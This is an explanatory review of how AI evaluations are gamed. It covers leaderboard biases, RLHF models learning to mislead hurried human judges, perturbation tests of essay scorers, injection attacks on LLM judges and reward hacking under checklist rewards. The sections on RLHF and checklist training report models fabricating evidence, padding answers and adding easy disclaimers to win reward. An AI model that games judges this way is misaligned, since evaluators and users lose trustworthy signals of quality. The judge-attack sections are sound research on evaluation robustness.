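The correction doesn't distinguish between voters liking an answer because it was long and liking it because the extra length was useful. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, after newer models had begun to sound more expressive. Arena cautions that this analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go along with better answers. This kind of regression also corrects only for the features included in it, so a developer who knows that it removes the benefit of length can still look for another style that voters like.

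Voters also respond to things unrelated to the answer. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reported two biases in votes that the site collected by turning ordinary chats into comparisons. Users favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena added a correction for each.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also raise its leaderboard score by privately testing many variants of a model, seeing how each does, and publishing only the score of the one it releases. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants that Meta was testing before the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has models on the same leaderboard, and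 they disclose this.

Picking the highest-scoring of several variants produces an apparent gain even if the variants are identical, because every score has some random error and the highest score usually belongs to a variant that was lucky. If the error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of ten identical variants will score about 15 points too high on average.

As a test, Singh and colleagues entered the same model in Arena twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who keeps the higher score benefits from the noise.

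The size of the gain is more disputed. The paper's simulation let the variants differ in real strength, and its reported gains are inconsistent, at about 100 points from ten variants in a summary but about 50 points from 20 in the main text. Arena objected that the result depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. A rough calculation supports Arena's estimate for identical variants. With 3,000 votes, the random error is about 6 points, so the best of 50 such scores would be about 14 points too high.

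New votes don't remove the gain from real differences between variants, since the chosen variant is more popular. Arena regards this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That is true if the leaderboard is meant to measure voters' preferences. If it is meant to measure usefulness or accuracy, private testing also lets a developer select whichever variant best pleases voters.

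The leaderboard site said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the version of Llama 4 Meta entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. TechCrunch reported that the customised version had ranked second and the ordinary one 32nd.

Developers also receive the questions users ask their models on the site, which they can use for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that this benchmark has only 500 questions and that a language model judges the answers, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

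Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows any developer to test several unreleased variants, subject to capacity, and receive the results privately. A model tested anonymously before release now carries a "preliminary" label until it has collected enough new votes. This deals with scores that were high by luck, but developers still have an incentive to please voters. Arena has also filtered out users with anomalous voting patterns since September 2025.

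In June 2026, Arena added a leaderboard for AI agents that relies on users' behaviour, such as retries and file downloads, as well as votes. Explicit measures have their own problems. One on this leaderboard originally scored how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass. Arena changed the formula in September.

### Training a model to win approval

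Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how training a model on a proxy for human approval affects the people who judge its answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward usually comes from a model that predicts human verdicts. They compared answers from before and after this training and checked them against known correct answers.

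One task was to answer a question about a long story by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. Two versions of this experiment used different reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on such arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. The other task was programming. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because a pilot study had found that people judged programs mainly by running a few simple tests.

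The human judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. They had three minutes for each answer about a story and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know which answers came from the trained model.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
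|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training than before. In the first row, the judges did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, so they hadn't become careless. After training, the model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

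The story task was hard to judge well in any case, because the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, and nobody can read that much carefully in three minutes. The results therefore apply to hurried judges and are weak evidence about experts who have several hours.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined the original code and found a more serious problem with the training. The reward model never received the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained received only the story's opening, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It could hardly learn to be correct, so persuasion was the main way to earn more reward.

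Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes. With the original set-up, they also saw the reward rise while accuracy slipped. They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The shortened stories therefore explain why the model learned so little, but the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning also affected the result.

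The original researchers stand by their conclusion. In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say many developers have to shorten texts in training, and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. This is a reasonable model of hurried supervision, but the original paper presented its set-up as standard practice and didn't mention either restriction. Its results are therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading.

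Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so its measurements are still valid for the answers the judges saw. People accepted more wrong answers from a model whose training had rewarded persuasion without checking facts. The programming result may be more reliable than the story results. Cut-off text affected about a third of the programming problems, and Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the programming effect.

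The reward in that experiment was an explicit two-item check rather than a holistic judgement. Its correlation with a judge's verdict was still 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between two judges. The judges could examine the whole program but in practice relied on a few simple tests, and a model trained to pass the two easy checks in the reward also learned to pass the judges' tests.

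## Altering answers by script to see whether the score moves

When a judge accepts a bad answer, it is often hard to tell which feature caused the error. Scripted tests address this by changing one feature at a time across many answers.

### How the test works

Testers start with answers that the engine has already scored, ideally a mixture of weak and strong ones. They choose an edit and decide what a fair marker would do about it. Putting the sentences of an essay in random order should lower its mark, for example, while copying the question into the answer should not raise it. After rescoring the edited answers, the testers work out the average shift:

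average shift = sum of (new score − old score) / number of answers

The average change in score can hide opposite effects. If an edit raises half of the scores by one point and lowers the other half by one point, the average change is zero, even though half of the writers would benefit from the edit. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues, 2020) therefore reports how many scores rise and how many fall, along with the average size of the rises and of the falls. For answers that deserve no credit, *Don’t take “nswvtnvakgxpm” for an answer* (Ding, Riordan and colleagues, 2020) uses the rejection rate, the share of these answers that the engine scores as zero.

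Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, call a scorer overstable if large changes to an essay barely affect its score, and oversensitive if a small change affects the score a lot. A writer can leave out work without losing marks if the scorer is overstable, and may gain marks by adding something trivial if it is oversensitive.

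Whether a score should change after an edit depends on what the test measures. A scoring engine should ignore misspellings in a test of teamwork but not in a test of spelling. Testers can also misjudge what an edit does to an answer. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge mark students' answers to science questions, and found that swapping words for synonyms reduced its accuracy more than any other edit. Some of the swaps had changed the meaning or broken the grammar, so the judge may have been right to mark those answers down rather than oversensitive to wording.

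### Shuffled words and random letters

Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, wanted exam boards to measure an engine's susceptibility to gaming before using it. They demonstrated a way to do this on open-source engines from a public short-answer scoring competition. Ding and colleagues report that the tricks included repeating an answer several times and adding words from the question or general academic vocabulary, and that the engines were vulnerable.

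Ding and colleagues used ten questions from the same competition and generated 25,000 worthless answers, 1,000 by each of 25 methods. These included random letters, random words, lists of nouns from the topic, correct answers with the words shuffled, and fluent text from GPT-2, an early language model. They gave the answers to two scorers. One was a conventional scorer that looked for sequences of letters and words, and the other was a neural network that learned its own features from marked answers.

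| Scorer | Agreement with human marks (1 is perfect) | Worthless answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.67 | 77% |
| Neural network | 0.77 | 53% |

The scorer whose scores agreed better with people's was also easier to fool, so an exam board that chose between the two on agreement alone would have picked the more vulnerable one.

In the study's best-known result, a scorer accepted up to 60% of the shuffled answers. The study counted any mark above zero as acceptance, and a shuffled correct answer still contains the right terms, so a teacher might well give a point for "bamboo pandas eat". Accepting random letters is a clearer failure, and each scorer had one question on which it accepted more than 90% of the random-letter answers. The conventional scorer gave full marks to the thirteen letters in the paper's title because it had learned to reward pairs of letters that are common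 in correct answers, such as "kg".

Scorers use fragments of words so that they can recognise misspelled ones. A pupil who misspells "bamboo" in a biology test, for example, should still get credit. Ding and colleagues found that removing the fragments could make the conventional scorer more robust, but such changes often made it worse at marking real answers.

### Neural essay scorers

Kabra and colleagues tested five essay scorers, four of them neural, by altering up to a quarter of each essay. Their program added song lyrics, political speeches or false statements, deleted the introduction or conclusion, introduced grammatical errors, and shuffled sentences. EASE, the one conventional engine, gave about 82% of the altered essays a higher score than the originals, though usually by a small amount. One neural scorer raised only about 7%. Another raised roughly half and lowered the other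 half by similar amounts, so its scores changed but didn't consistently fall. Adding false statements raised about half of the scores from two of the five engines.

Kabra and colleagues also asked 200 people to mark some of the altered essays. Depending on the edit, between 69% and 92% of participants marked the altered version lower than the original. The researchers claim that all participants did, but their results show that 3% to 15% gave the altered version a higher mark. The researchers chose the cases for this survey partly by how the scorers had behaved on them, so the cases are not a neutral sample. Participants also saw the original essay, which an exam reader would not, and this makes an inserted song lyric easy to spot.

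Singla and colleagues investigated why three neural scorers produced such results. They estimated how much each word contributed to an essay's score and deleted the words that contributed least. A scorer built on the language model BERT kept at least 95% of its original agreement with human marks when a quarter of the words were deleted, and the other two did so with even more words deleted. Shuffling the sentences changed the three scorers' results by an average of 10%, 2% and 3%, and almost half of the scores that changed went up. They conclude that the scorers worked like a bag of words, which records the words an essay contains and ignores their order. The newer scorers used far more sophisticated models of language but had much the same weakness that McGee found when he reversed an essay about the heart in 2001.

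The same scorers were oversensitive to certain short phrases. An automated search found sets of three words that could shift the score of a 350-word essay by half the scale. The paper puts the success rate above 95%, but in its detailed results, three-word phrases raised every score on one question and only about two fifths of them on another. The search required access to the inside of the scorer, which a candidate wouldn't have. But phrases found for one question often worked on others, so a single leak could have helped many candidates.

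Two experts in language testing compared samples of the original and altered essays. They agreed that every shuffled or shortened essay should have lost marks, and that the added phrases should have lowered the score only slightly.

The scorers' weaknesses differed from e-rater's. Singla and colleagues found that rare words of the kind in Perelman's nonsense essays tended to lower the scores, so candidates who had memorised long words to raise their e-rater scores might have done worse on these scorers.

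### An LLM-based scorer, factor by factor

Walsh and Ivan applied the method to a newer kind of scorer. In their test, students describe how they would handle a difficult situation, such as a quarrel between two people leading a group project, and receive scores from 1 to 5 for skills such as collaboration. Large language models from the GPT-5 family check each answer for relevant features, and a regression turns those features into a score.

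The researchers used 545 answers, which averaged 54 words and were spread fairly evenly over the scale. The last column of the table gives the shift relative to the spread of the scores, so −1 means a fall of about one standard deviation.

| Change to the answer | Average score (originally 3.11) | Relative shift |
|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the whole answer | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A sentence naming the skill under test | 3.09 | −0.01 |
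| A summary of the scenario | 3.12 | +0.01 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful | 3.28 | +0.16 |
| Random errors in 10% of characters | 3.21 | +0.09 |
| Random errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Random errors in 50% of characters | 1.70 | −1.28 |
| A rewrite in much simpler language | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| A rewrite in more complex language | 3.22 | +0.10 |
| An answer to another question on the same skill | 2.38 | −0.62 |
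| An answer to a question on a different skill | 1.69 | −1.33 |

Padding, the most reliable trick against older engines, didn't raise scores. Adding a summary of the scenario made answers 77% longer but didn't change the average score, and repeating the whole answer lowered it. Walsh and Ivan contrast this with an earlier study by Ravindran and Choi, in which repeating the answer raised scores by 0.93 on a six-point scale. The difference may come as much from the choice of features as from the language model, since the developers designed the system to reward evidence of personal skills rather than writing quality.

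The stock sentence, about 12 words of shell text, raised scores slightly, by 0.17 points on average. The standard deviation of the scores also fell from 1.17 to 1.02, which would happen if weak answers gained more than strong ones. A coaching school would supply several such sentences, but Walsh and Ivan tried only one, so their study can't show whether the effects add up.

Some of the smaller shifts are probably noise. Random typing errors in a tenth of the characters can hardly improve an answer, yet the average score rose by 0.10. With 22 comparisons in the study, one or two might look like real effects by chance. The penalty for off-topic answers is far too large to be noise. Still, 65% of the answers written for a question on a different skill scored above the minimum, as did 87% of those written for another question on the same skill. Someone who memorised one good answer about collaboration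 and used it on the wrong question would score lower than usual, but would probably still get some credit.

Both researchers work for the company that runs the test, and they studied one system on one low-stakes test. They recommend similar trials for other scorers, especially those that use less capable models or have the language model assign the score directly.

### Answers with nothing in them

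The most extreme edit replaces every answer with the same text, whatever the question. This shows how much credit a scorer gives to a response that ignores the question. AI researchers call a system that responds this way a "null model". Deng and colleagues cite work by Zheng and colleagues in which null models achieved surprisingly high win rates on some benchmarks where a language model compares answers. If a system can win on a benchmark without reading the question, the benchmark provides little evidence about the other systems on its leaderboard.

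Deng and colleagues ran their own version with Qwen 2.5, a 72-billion-parameter language model, as the judge. They gave it the question, a correct reference answer and the marking guidelines, but replaced the students' answers with uninformative words, requests for a good mark, or text imitating the format of a score. The judge rejected more than 90% of these replacements. In some of the cases it accepted, it seems to have credited the student with reasoning that appeared only in the reference answer.

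The judge was less strict with real answers, and often rated irrelevant ones as partially correct when it had to sort them into five categories. A scorer can therefore pass this check and still be easy to fool, because an empty answer is easier to recognise than a plausible one that misses the point.

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes a much worse result from Zhao and colleagues (2025), who studied language models that check answers during reinforcement learning. These models marked inputs as trivial as a punctuation mark, or a phrase that introduces reasoning but gives none, as correct in up to 80% of cases. That figure is the worst across several inputs and benchmarks, while Deng and colleagues describe the overall pattern for one judge, so the two findings are compatible. The worst case matters more for training, however,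 because the model being trained only needs to discover one such input.

### Attacks written for LLM judges

Testers have also tried attacks like the instructions some researchers hid in their preprints for AI reviewers. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, built RobustJudge, a test suite with 15 attacks, eight defences and 13 judge models. Each test starts with a good reference answer and a deliberately poor answer that a person has checked. Eight attacks make a fixed edit to the poor answer, such as adding an instruction to the judge or a false line of reasoning in the answer's favour. The other seven search automatically for wording that raises the mark.

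The strongest attack combined several fixed edits. On translation tasks it succeeded in 94.55% of cases when the judge gave marks out of ten. This figure needs care, because the paper adjusts each mark for changes in the answer's quality:

net shift = (new mark − old mark) / 10 − (new quality − old quality)

Quality here is an automatic estimate between 0 and 1. For translations, it compares the answer with the reference. Any net shift above zero counts as a success. If the mark stays at 3 while the estimated quality falls from 0.40 to 0.38, the attack counts as a success even though the writer has gained nothing. The success rate therefore mixes real gains with this kind of overstability.

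The average net shift is a better measure than the success rate of how much an attack gains. Seven attacks on GPT-5 had a success rate of 83%, but their average net shift was equivalent to only about 1.2 marks out of ten. For the open model gpt-oss-120B, the success rate was 92% and the shift about 2.6 marks. Neither reasoning ability nor special training as a judge consistently protected models. Most of the judges were small open models, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest current ones. Al Masoud and colleagues report that Maloyan and Namiot found attacks succeeded 50% to 68% of the time on open models and 27% to 44% on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

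The wording of the judge's instructions had a large but inconsistent effect. With one set of instructions, a particular attack made the small model Mistral-7B prefer the poor translation 96% of the time but never succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B. With a different set, the attack succeeded 49% of the time against Mistral and 73% of the time against Llama.

These trials also offer a rough test of whether written criteria make a judge harder to manipulate. One set of instructions had no criteria, and two others listed qualities to consider. Across three attacks and four judges, the poor translation won an average of 19% of the time without criteria, and 20% and 25% with them, so there is no sign that the criteria helped. However, the instructions differed in other ways too, and general criteria are much vaguer than a checklist of specific items.

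The task also mattered. Attacks succeeded in 70% of comparisons between news summaries, but in only 28% to 31% of those involving logic, mathematics or factual knowledge. A judge is harder to persuade when it can check a definite answer than when it must assess the quality of a summary.

### Marks and comparisons

According to Al Masoud and colleagues, Raina and colleagues (2024) found that a judge is harder to manipulate when it chooses between two answers than when it marks each one separately. They used a small open model to find short phrases that raised the marks of almost any text, and the phrases also worked on larger judges. The phrases changed absolute marks much more than they changed choices between two texts. This is likely because, in a comparison, the same phrase must push the judge towards the first answer when it appears there, and towards the second when the order is switched.

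Li and colleagues' strongest attack succeeded in 94.55% of cases with marks and 51.06% with comparisons, but these rates can't be compared directly because they use different measures of success. Suppose an attack raises a poor answer from 3 to 5 out of ten, and the reference answer would get 8. The attack succeeds with marks because the score rose, but fails with comparisons because the poor answer still loses to the reference.

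The rate for comparisons also needs a baseline. The researchers present each pair in both orders, so a judge that always picked the first answer would fail half the time even without an attack. In the same paper's trials of different instructions, which also used translations, the strongest attack won only 20% to 27% of comparisons on average. A fairer test would score the attacked answer and the reference separately and count how often the attacked answer scored higher. That rate could be compared directly with the rate for pairwise choices.

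Li and colleagues also had one judge choose among as many as ten answers, and found that attacks succeeded less often than with two. Part of that decline is due to chance, because a judge choosing at random would pick the attacked answer half the time from two answers and a tenth of the time from ten.

Pairwise comparisons can fail badly against an attack designed for them. Al Masoud and colleagues report that Shi and colleagues (2024) used an optimisation method to make judges select a chosen answer from a set of candidates, with success rates between 89% and 99%. The null models that won on automatic benchmarks also won through pairwise comparison. Pairwise comparison therefore seems to offer some protection against a generic trick added to any answer, but much less against an attacker who can optimise for the judge and the format.

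### Tricks that no script contains

The result of a scripted test depends on how well the script chooses its edits. Singla and colleagues deleted about 40% of the words in essays marked by one neural scorer, and the scores changed by less than 1%. In an earlier study that they cite, deleting a similar number of words from essays for the same scorer had lowered the score by 20%. The effect was smaller for Singla and colleagues because they chose the words that contributed least to the score. Testers who had seen only the earlier result would have greatly overestimated the scorer's ability to detect missing text.

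Li and colleagues saw something similar when they tested PAI-Judge, a commercial service from Alibaba. Six of their standard attacks barely changed the marks of a flawed answer. They then had a language model rewrite the answer repeatedly in response to the scores, and added irrelevant text of different lengths. The overall mark varied between about 4 and 8 out of ten, although the answer still contained the errors. The mark didn't rise steadily with length, and on a second version of the service it sometimes dropped to about 1. They tested a single answer, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is. But someone who can resubmit an answer many times needs only one version that scores well.

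Automated search does not always find a weakness either. In RobustJudge, the searches that used a model's internal workings did worse than simple fixed edits and, on average, did not raise scores at all. Li and colleagues limited the number of attempts in every search, and some of the wording came from a model other than the one they were attacking, so a longer search on the target model might have done better.

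Scripted tests can also exaggerate a risk, because the program adds its trick to a finished answer, while a candidate has to spend time on it. If a stock sentence replaces a useful idea, the candidate may lose more marks than the sentence gains.

Most of these tests alter the answer and leave the criteria alone, but Al Masoud and colleagues describe an attack, called rubric-induced preference drift, that subtly changes the judge's rubric. The judge still did well on standard checks, but in the areas the attacker had targeted, its accuracy fell by up to 9.5% on helpfulness and 27.9% on harmlessness. Independent evaluators rated the altered rubrics higher than the originals. Some AI developers have a language model write the rubric, as Gunjal and colleagues did, and a careful reading may not reveal how a small change of wording affects the scores.

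## Training models against checklists and against holistic scores

Training experiments compare checklists and holistic scores most directly. Researchers can train two copies of a model on the same questions, rewarding one with a checklist and the other with a holistic score, and then grade both with a measure not used in training.

Much of the worry about holistic scores comes from earlier experiments of this kind. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) treated one large reward model as the true standard, trained smaller reward models to imitate it, and optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. These reward models gave each answer a single number and had no written criteria. A checklist seemed like a remedy because each item names something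 a judge can look for.

### Early gains from checklists

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues had a language model write a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests. Several small models first answered the request. A larger model then listed the ways such answers could fail, turned them into yes-or-no questions and rated the importance of each from 0 to 100. Each item's score was the average of 25 marks from a judge model. For items that software can check exactly, such as how often a letter appears, a short program contributed half of the score.

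The trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is small by current standards, with seven billion parameters. It wrote two answers to each request, and training made it more likely to write answers like the one with the higher weighted average. The researchers trained another copy with the same judge and almost the same instructions, but no checklist. On InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, training with the checklist raised the model's score from 78.1 to 84.1, while training with the judge's overall mark lowered it to 76.1.

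The checklist was the only reward that improved results on all five benchmarks. But one conventional reward model did much better than the checklist on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and another came within a point of it on InFoBench. Also, three of the five benchmarks measure whether an answer meets specific requirements, which is close to what a checklist rewards.

Viswanathan and colleagues also saw reward hacking in early trials, where the model sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, presumably because an overview can touch on every checklist item. So they added an item to every checklist, with the maximum importance of 100, for whether the response addresses the request directly, leaves out unnecessary material and suits the context. The published gains therefore come from checklists that include one holistic item.

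Their training method also limited how far a trick could develop. All the answers came from the model before training, so training could not reinforce new tricks that emerged along the way.

Gunjal and colleagues did allow this, since their model wrote new answers throughout training. Their best results came from implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one mark. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, a model trained this way scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than one trained on an overall mark given without a checklist. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it scored up to 7% higher. They found the weighted sum less effective overall and warned that fixed weights "can be brittle".

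A smaller experiment helps separate the value of the checklist from the value of the information in it. In each case below, the judge gave one overall score, and only the material it received changed.

| What the judge had besides the question and the answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A checklist written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
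| A checklist written by people | 34.8% |
| A checklist written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Most of the improvement came from telling the judge what a good answer contains, and giving it a reference answer worked about as well as giving it the weakest checklist. None of the results in the table depend on an explicit formula. They support giving the judge this information, which can also be done when it scores holistically.

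Both main comparisons have weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, judged the answers in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes would have scored well in both. HealthBench also adds up checklist items, so it would tend to reward the same padding that training did. Neither problem affects the multiple-choice results, where the gain was much smaller.

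### Credit that a stricter panel rejects

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), a team that includes three of the same researchers, later measured how often such a judge gives credit by mistake. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with an additive checklist. One pair of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the same answers against the same items. On a sample of ordinary answers, the weaker judge had agreed with the panel on 83% of medical items and 76% of scientific ones, and the stronger judge on 92% of both.

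The researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. An item counts as newly credited if the training judge passes it at one checkpoint but didn't pass it at the one before. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited items that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited items

Suppose the judge has newly credited three items with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three panel models reject the item with weight 5. The rate is 5/10, or 50%. If one panel model had accepted that item, the rate would be zero, so the measure is deliberately conservative.

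| Judge used in training | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The rate is a proportion, so it can rise even if the model isn't exploiting the judge more often. This happens when genuine improvements become rarer and the number of mistaken credits stays the same. With the weaker judge, genuine improvement did stop. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. The HealthBench score, which another model graded, peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277. With the stronger judge, it ended at 0.316.

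When the researchers repeated the medical run with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again began near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points. They had the budget for only one run of each configuration, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

The team used language models to help sort 53,447 mistaken credits by cause. In 36% of them, the judge had passed an item with several parts when the answer met only some. In 35%, it had read something into the answer that wasn't there, and in 29% it had accepted a loose match, such as a related concept. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. Conjunctive aggregation is vulnerable to the first kind of error, because a group of requirements that must all hold is itself an item with several parts. If the judge passes the group when the answer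 meets only some of the requirements, the protection is lost.

Mahmoud and colleagues also put the checklist items into the untrained model's instructions and asked it to follow them. The panel gave its medical answers 0.75, compared with 0.25 without the list. Training with hundreds of rounds of feedback on the items from the weaker judge never raised the score above 0.38.

They turned this into a warning signal that needs no panel. It measures how much the probability the model assigns to its checklist-aware answers drops when the checklist is removed. If training is teaching the model the checklist's requirements, this gap should narrow. In all four main runs, the signal closely tracked the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. When the weaker judge was used for training, its score gave no such warning because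 it peaked at or near the end of the run.

### Better on the list, worse as an answer

A more accurate judge did not solve the whole problem. Three panel models compared answers to 500 questions from the medical model trained with the stronger judge and from the untrained model. With the checklist, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

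Their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The overall rating fell from 4.91 to 3.89.

These judges had no checklist, but they were instructed to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. The trained model's habits fit the description of the lower-scoring answer fairly well, so the 78.4% partly reflects the prompt. The conflict was also milder on HealthBench's own questions, where the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Among questions with a clear winner under both methods, the trained model won with the checklist but lost to the untrained model without it in 33% of cases, compared with 70% on the team's own questions.

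Mahmoud and colleagues trace the conflict to what checklists leave out. They had a language model classify 12,956 items by what the judge must look for. Items that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or clear formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that reward the absence of errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should include is fairly easy, but an answer can be misleading, bloated or slightly wrong in almost endless ways.

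During training, the share of presence-based items the model met, by weight, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based items it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Given each type's share of the total weight, the gain on presence added about 13.4 points out of 100 and the loss on absence subtracted less than 0.2. The largest increase, from 26% to 60%, was on items asking for safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer.

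The answers also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. For a given question, the model tended to meet more presence-based items at checkpoints where its answer was longer, but length was not linked to how many absence-based items it met. Longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to absence-based items, which may be one reason the conflict was milder there.

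The researchers note that this evidence is correlational. They did not train a model on a checklist with more absence-based items to see whether quality improved.

### The same items, combined differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found the same reversal but attributed much of it to the weighted sum, which lets a model make up for a missed decision with easy points. To test this, the study kept the wording of the items and changed only how it converted the verdicts into a reward. The main experiments trained the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on medical questions for 300 steps, with three runs for each reward.

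The study graded every model on two scales from HealthBench, coverage and appropriateness. Coverage uses detailed items written for each question, much like the training checklists. Appropriateness applies criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in other text. Each row of the table after the first corresponds to a different reward.

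| Reward in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, with adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same items in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same checklist, one overall mark from 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
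| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Training against the weighted sum lowered the model's appropriateness score by 28.1 points. Grouping the items recovered 8.9 of those points, and using the overall mark recovered 10.7. Both also gave better coverage than the weighted sum, even though coverage is the scale closest to what the sum rewards. Grouping did slightly worse than the overall mark, but its results varied so much between runs that the difference means little.

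The "holistic" judge in this comparison was given the entire checklist, so the experiment compares two ways of using the same criteria and doesn't test a judge with no criteria. Judges without criteria did worse in the experiments of Viswanathan and colleagues and Gunjal and colleagues, but the final tests in those studies often rewarded coverage, and neither study had a separate measure like appropriateness. A judge without a checklist might have done better on that measure, or much worse.

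None of the rewards in the table restored appropriateness to the untrained model's 54.1. The untrained model had an advantage because its short, cautious answers contained little that could bury the main advice, though they also missed most of the detailed items. A larger model with eight billion parameters showed a similar pattern, scoring 62.5 before training, 29.5 with the weighted sum, about 41 with grouping and 47.6 with the overall mark.

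### Grouping by the stages of a consultation

The last row of the table is the study's own method, called ProRubric. A language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a failure clause. The judge then gives each paragraph a single yes or no. (Another proposal, Rubric Dropout, keeps the sum but leaves out items at random.)

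One training question comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original checklist has 32 items with a total weight of 233. ProRubric combines them into four weighted groups: recognising the emergency (59), explaining possible causes (118), describing the likely examinations (36) and communicating clearly (20). An answer fails the emergency group if it treats the situation as non-urgent, whatever else it contains. It also fails if it correctly tells the person to go to hospital but omits the advice not to eat or drink.

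The score is still the sum of the groups' points, so an answer that fails to recognise the emergency but completes the other three groups gets 174 out of 233, or 75%. This is probably one reason the trained model still fell short. Its answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's, because adding material for another group still raised the score.

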